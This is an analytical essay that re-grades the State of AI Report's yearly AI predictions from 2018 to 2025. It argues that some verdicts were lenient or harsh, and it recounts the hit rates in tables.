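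The State of AI Report also graded too early its 2023 prediction that a generative AI media company would be investigated, doing so a month before the 2024 election. The best-known case was a fake robocall in President Biden's voice. Federal regulators had by then penalized the political consultant and the phone company involved, but not the maker of the voice software. The report could have graded both predictions on what happened if it had left them open for another year.

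### What nobody predicted

The State of AI Report 2022 came out seven weeks before ChatGPT, but none of its nine predictions was about a chatbot for the general public. Hogarth and Benaich came close with predictions of a language model trained on far more data, a large investment in a company like OpenAI, and payments from AI companies to websites for training text.

This omission doesn't affect their score, because the score counts only events they predicted. The strict hit rate of 48% measures precision, which is the share of predictions that came true. It doesn't measure recall, which is the share of important events that were predicted. Calculating recall would require an agreed list of everything important that happened.

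In a rough comparison with the main stories in Benaich's 2026 launch essay, the 2025 predictions anticipated the data center backlash and some of the progress in science. They missed the US directive that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, the $285 billion fall in software shares in February, and the calls from people at the leading labs to slow AI development.

The misses appear to show that the report's authors expect too much of AI, whereas other forecasters have recently expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had underestimated progress. Todd's own forecast was more bullish than most, and it put AI's score on the FrontierMath test at 32% by the end of 2026. The actual score reached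 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

The two findings are compatible because most of the forecasts Todd examined were numbers or dates, which can be too low or too late as well as too high or too early. A prediction that something will pass a threshold can't fail by being too cautious. For example, two of Hogarth and Benaich's predictions count as hits despite being too low. In 2022 they predicted that generative audio tools would attract over 100,000 developers, and a year later two companies each claimed more than a million users. They also predicted an investment of over $1 billion in an AGI company, and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI.

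## How generous the grading is

All of the State of AI Report's hit rates depend on its authors' own verdicts. One can check these by re-grading each prediction, which means asking whether every condition in its original wording came true between publication and the next edition, or by the prediction's own deadline if it had one. Evidence that the authors didn't cite counts too. A prediction that meets every condition is a hit. One that fails a condition is a partial if it fits the website's definition of a partial, and otherwise a miss.

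The re-grades lower eight verdicts and raise four, which leaves 29 hits instead of 33. Another seven hits are open to dispute. The other 50 verdicts stand, though the evidence for some is thin.

### Near misses counted as hits

In October 2021 Hogarth and Benaich predicted that small image models combining transformers and convolutional networks would match the record on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. Google's CoAtNet-7 held the record, with 2.44 billion parameters and 90.88% accuracy. A year later they graded the prediction "Yes" because Google's MaxViT had "almost matched" it. MaxViT had 475 million parameters, about a fifth of CoAtNet-7's, and 89.53% accuracy. It met neither the size target nor the accuracy target, so the re-grade is a partial.

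A 2022 prediction came closer. It required a leading language model to train on ten times more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had used 1.4 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process). The State of AI Report counts this as a hit because GPT-4 reportedly used about 13 trillion tokens, or 9.3 times as many. Rounding that up to ten is reasonable, but OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. The model was also supposed to prove the value of more data rather than more parameters. GPT-4 couldn't prove that because it reportedly also had far more parameters than Chinchilla. The re-grade is again a partial.

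Another 2021 prediction was that transformers would replace an older type of network in world models, which are a system's internal simulations of its surroundings. Agents using these models were predicted to beat humans in "large and rich game environments" after training by reinforcement learning (RL), which means trial and error with rewards. Hogarth and Benaich cited DeepMind's Gato and the University of Geneva's IRIS, but acknowledged on the same slide that Gato "is not trained with RL". IRIS was a better example, and it outscored humans in 10 of 26 Atari games, but old Atari games are neither large nor rich. The website counts the prediction as a hit because the two systems "make progress in this direction", but that fits a partial better.

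The State of AI Report predicted in 2018 that a major research institution would "go dark" and stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". The report counted two examples. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, had decided to keep its research private by default, and OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 language model. Neither was mainly worried about geopolitics. The institute feared that its work might speed up dangerous AI, and OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam. The prediction was right about the secrecy but not the reason for it, so it should be graded as partial.

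### Changed wording

In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that a large AI company would acquire a chip company focused on inference, which means running a model after it is trained. The 2024 scorecard changed "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and graded the prediction a hit. It cited reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was raising huge sums, and the fact that the big cloud companies were building their own chips. But Amazon had offered its own inference chip, Inferentia, since 2019, four years before the prediction. The only acquisition that comes close is SoftBank's purchase of Graphcore in July 2024, but SoftBank is mainly an investor and Graphcore's chips were for training as well as inference. AI companies did want more control over inference hardware, so the re-grade here is "partial".

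The State of AI Report's list of predictions uses the broader version of this one, with a note about the change, despite the promise never to edit a prediction's wording.

The wording of a 2020 prediction changed in the opposite direction. The original was "we see the first 10 trillion parameter model", but on the 2021 scorecard Hogarth and Benaich made this a "dense" model, one that uses all its parameters for every input. A dense model is harder to build than a sparse model of the same size, which uses only some of its parameters for each input. They graded the prediction a hit because Microsoft had shown that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters. However, Microsoft was testing its training software and did not produce a finished model.

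Better evidence for the original wording appeared on 8 October 2021, four days before the scorecard came out, when Alibaba researchers published a paper on M6-10T. The model had 10 trillion parameters and was trained in ten days on 512 chips. It was sparse, so it would have failed the scorecard's version of the prediction. The paper also came out a week after the 2020 slide's twelve-month deadline. The prediction still counts as a hit if the deadline is the next edition, but a strict judge could reject it.

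The wording of a third prediction is uncertain. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists all ten of that year's predictions, and nine match the State of AI Report's website exactly. In the post, the other prediction is that Trump "issues an unconstitutional executive order to ban state AI legislation". The website's version requires the Supreme Court to find the order unconstitutional. Either the post reworded the prediction or someone at the State of AI Report did so after publication. The post's version doesn't specify who decides whether the order is unconstitutional, so a partial grade is reasonable under either wording.

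### Evidence from before the prediction

The clearest example of old evidence is the October 2023 prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024. The State of AI Report graded this a hit, claiming that "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, "already did this". That song had spread online in April 2023, six months before the prediction, and streaming services removed it within days. It reached neither list. The report also cites an AI song that got to number 27 in Germany. That song did chart, but too low and on a different chart, so the re-grade is a partial, though a harsher judge could call it a miss.

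There is a similar problem with the 2024 prediction that an app made by someone who couldn't code would go viral, for example by reaching Apple's App Store Top 100. The State of AI Report cited Formula Bot, a tool for writing spreadsheet formulas, which attracted 100,000 visitors overnight, but that happened in 2022, before the prediction was made. AI coding tools were so popular by 2025 that another app may well have qualified, but the report doesn't name one, so the re-grade is a miss until someone identifies one.

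One older hit is harder to judge. On 29 June 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would make a "significant research breakthrough". It later cited Chinese victories in ActivityNet, a video-recognition contest, but the conference that hosted the contest had ended a week before the prediction. It also cited a system that trained an image classifier on ImageNet in four minutes, which researchers at Tencent and Hong Kong Baptist University published that July. That system met the deadline, but whether a speed record is a significant breakthrough is a matter of opinion.

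The other is the 2019 prediction that a large company outside the five American technology giants would adopt privacy-preserving machine learning. Hogarth and Benaich cited MELLODDY, a project that lets drug companies train shared models without showing each other their data. The project began on 1 June 2019, almost four weeks before the prediction. The companies didn't have a working platform until 2020, so one can argue that they adopted the technique in time. But the prediction also mentioned "user privacy policy", and MELLODDY protects drug research rather than users.

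A verdict can be right even when the evidence cited for it is weak. Hogarth and Benaich cited three papers to show that DeepMind had made a breakthrough in the physical sciences, but two were about mathematics. Elsewhere in the same deck, they describe a much better example, a DeepMind system that controlled the plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor.

### Anthropic and the authors' investments

In 2022 the State of AI Report predicted that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", which work on making AI systems do what people intend. The scorecard counts this as a hit because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion in September 2023. The report's page of successes instead cites the $450 million that Anthropic raised in May 2023, partly for safety research.

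Anthropic does a lot of safety research, but it also builds and sells some of the most capable AI models. In a funding chart in the 2022 deck, Hogarth and Benaich counted Anthropic's money as safety investment, so they didn't invent that category afterwards to grade their prediction as correct. But in the same deck they called Conjecture, a London company, the "first well funded startup purely focusing on AGI alignment", which implies that Anthropic wasn't focused only on alignment. In 2021 they had predicted that Anthropic would become a "third pole of AGI research".

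Hogarth owned shares in Anthropic when he helped write both predictions, and disclosed this in both decks. He had left the report by the time the alignment prediction was graded. Air Street Press' *The State of AI Report 5 Years* explains that he left to lead the British government's AI Safety Taskforce. He and Benaich marked the "third pole" prediction wrong while he was still a co-author.

His investments did help on another slide in the 2022 deck, headed "Bonus! Predictions, revisited", where Hogarth and Benaich changed four old misses to "Yes" and one to "Sort of". They regraded the 2019 prediction that a major AI company would substantially alter its governance because Anthropic had set itself up as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. But the prediction was about an existing company changing its governance, and Anthropic was new. They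 changed the prediction about defense start-ups to "Yes" because of Helsing, in which Hogarth had also invested.

A third upgrade relied on the claim that Britain had blocked NVIDIA's purchase of Arm, but the companies abandoned the deal while regulators were still examining it. The website keeps the original verdicts for all five upgraded predictions. With the upgrades, the record would be 37 hits, 14 partials and 18 misses, a strict rate of 54%, which is considerably better than the score the authors kept.

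The grade for the 2022 prediction about user-generated content also depends on how one classifies a company. The prediction was that a major site, such as Reddit, would sell its users' content to an AI start-up for training. The State of AI Report counted this as correct, citing a six-year agreement between OpenAI and Shutterstock, a picture agency. Shutterstock's contributors upload their own work, but they are suppliers who hope to sell it. Reddit signed with OpenAI in May 2024, seven months after the prediction was graded.

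### Harsh verdicts

Some verdicts are too severe. In 2022 the State of AI Report predicted that NVIDIA would announce a strategic relationship with "an AGI focused organisation". It graded this only a partial because NVIDIA had invested in several (Cohere, Inflection and Adept) "rather than one". The prediction should count as a hit because it required only one such relationship, and NVIDIA's relationship with Inflection was clearly strategic. Besides investing in Inflection, NVIDIA was helping it build a cluster of 22,000 chips.

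The 2018 prediction that deep learning would continue to dominate was graded partial, but it should have been graded correct, because no serious alternative had appeared by June 2019. The justification for the grade begins with "Yes" and adds that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

The 2023 edition predicted that the market for technology listings would recover, with at least one major AI company going public. The report marked this prediction partial because Cerebras, a chip designer, had only filed to go public. It overlooked Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect processors in AI data centers, and Tempus AI, which applies AI to medical data. Both listed on Nasdaq in the first half of 2024 at valuations above $5 billion.

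The State of AI Report graded its prediction about GPU debt funds, which would lend money for AI chips, as a miss because there was "no debt route yet". That reason was incorrect, since CoreWeave had borrowed $2.3 billion against its chips in August 2023, two months before the prediction, in addition to the $7.5 billion loan of May 2024. However, these were loans to one company rather than new funds, and CoreWeave kept selling shares, so the debt didn't replace equity. Learn Prompting's *Key Takeaways from State of AI Report 2024 and 2025 Predictions* attributes the miss to the lack of "official" GPU debt funds, which is more defensible. The re-grade is a partial.

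Some outside readers think the authors are generally hard on themselves. In the LessWrong post, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, suggests they could have claimed seven or eight out of ten for their 2024 predictions instead of five. The post's author considers five "tough but fair".

Ó hÉigeartaigh describes several of the verdicts as borderline "no's", and *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* lists the predictions about sovereign investment and the EU's AI Act as "No", though the website marks both as partials. The 2025 list may have counted "Sort of" as "No". If it didn't, the website has raised both verdicts since 2025, despite the promise not to revise verdicts quietly. Counting both as misses would lower the overall half-credit rate from 57% to 56%.

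### Whether the 2026 round was stricter

The State of AI Report was stricter about counting hits in October 2026. It had predicted that an AI film would win major audience praise and cause a backlash. The short film *Thanksgiving Day* won Frame Forward's public vote, and the cinema chain AMC then declined to screen it after a backlash. The report graded this prediction as a partial because broader acclaim was unproven. It also gave a partial to the prediction about scientific discoveries, because experts didn't broadly agree that the reported discoveries were significant. Both predictions would have been hits by the standards used to count MaxViT and Gato as hits, and the year's strict rate would have been 40% rather than 20%.

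However, one of the year's two hits looks leniently graded. The prediction was that a major AI lab would return to releasing its best models openly in order to win over the US administration. The State of AI Report cites models from Poolside and NVIDIA and a commitment from Reflection. Poolside and Reflection are hardly major labs, NVIDIA had never stopped releasing open models, and none of the examples shows that winning over the administration was the motive.

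Partial grades didn't become much harder to earn either. The State of AI Report gave one to the prediction that a cyberattack would trigger an emergency NATO or UN debate on AI security, because the UN Security Council had discussed AI risks that September. The council had been discussing AI since July 2023, and no cyberattack had triggered the September discussion.

Still, something relevant had happened in all five of the 2026 partials. Nothing relevant had happened for the 2023 prediction about an investigation of a generative AI media company, but it got a partial because there was "still time". The same scorecard gave the prediction of a billion-dollar training run a miss, with the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year". No qualifying investigation followed, so the re-grade for the investigation prediction is also a miss.

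### The recount

These are the twelve verdicts that change:

| Edition | Prediction | Published verdict | Re-grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | A research institution goes dark over geopolitics | Hit | Partial |
| 2018 | Deep learning remains dominant | Partial | Hit |
| 2021 | Agents with transformer world models beat humans in rich games | Hit | Partial |
| 2021 | Small hybrid models match the ImageNet record | Hit | Partial |
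| 2022 | A language model trains on ten times Chinchilla's data | Hit | Partial |
| 2022 | NVIDIA announces a relationship with an AGI organization | Partial | Hit |
| 2023 | An AI song reaches one of two named lists | Hit | Partial |
| 2023 | A large AI company acquires an inference chip company | Hit | Partial |
| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces an investigation | Partial | Miss |
| 2023 | A major AI company goes public | Partial | Hit |
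| 2023 | Financial institutions launch GPU debt funds | Miss | Partial |
| 2024 | A non-coder's app goes viral | Hit | Miss |

Six of the seven disputed hits are the Chinese breakthrough, MELLODDY, the 10 trillion parameter model, alignment funding, Shutterstock and the return to open models. The seventh is the 2024 prediction that leading labs would change how they collect data once copyright cases began reaching trial. The main evidence for it is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which paid for past conduct and avoided a trial.

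The severe count below treats all seven as partials and applies the eight reductions but not the four increases. The generous count applies only the increases.

| Count | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |
| Re-grade | 29 | 16 | 24 | 42% | 54% |
| Severe | 19 | 25 | 25 | 28% | 46% |
| Generous | 36 | 11 | 22 | 52% | 60% |

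The half-credit rate changes less because most disputes are over whether a prediction is a hit or a partial, a difference of only half a point. The errors go in both directions, which looks more like loose grading than an effort to raise the score.

### The authors' defense

The authors' defense is that readers can check the published reasons and disagree. This works quite well, and few forecasters make their mistakes as easy to find. The published reasons are enough to show that MaxViT missed the threshold and that the verdict on the NVIDIA prediction was too harsh.

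The website leaves out some of the most useful information, which readers can find only by following the links to the original slides. It omits the admission that Gato wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, and the caveat that nobody knew if Microsoft's huge models would learn any better than existing ones. The State of AI Report's advice to be suspicious of partials doesn't help much, because seven of the eight verdicts lowered in the re-grades had originally been graded as hits.

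Readers who find a mistake also have no formal way to get it corrected. The State of AI Report revisited old verdicts in 2022 to find predictions that had come true late, but it did not look for hits it should have withdrawn.

Outside coverage has provided little check on the grading. TIME's *State of AI 2023* (2023) reported that five of the nine predictions from 2022 had proved accurate, the same number as in the State of AI Report's own grading. The LessWrong post's prediction markets on the 2025 predictions would be settled by the report's own verdicts. An AI model would judge only the predictions that the report left ungraded.

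Independent judges would have no stake in the score and could overturn the report's grade on a case like Formula Bot. The Chinese breakthrough would be harder for them to grade, because they would still have to decide what "significant" meant. To settle that, the State of AI Report would need to include resolution criteria with each prediction, such as a list of the labs that count as major or the prize that a breakthrough has to win.
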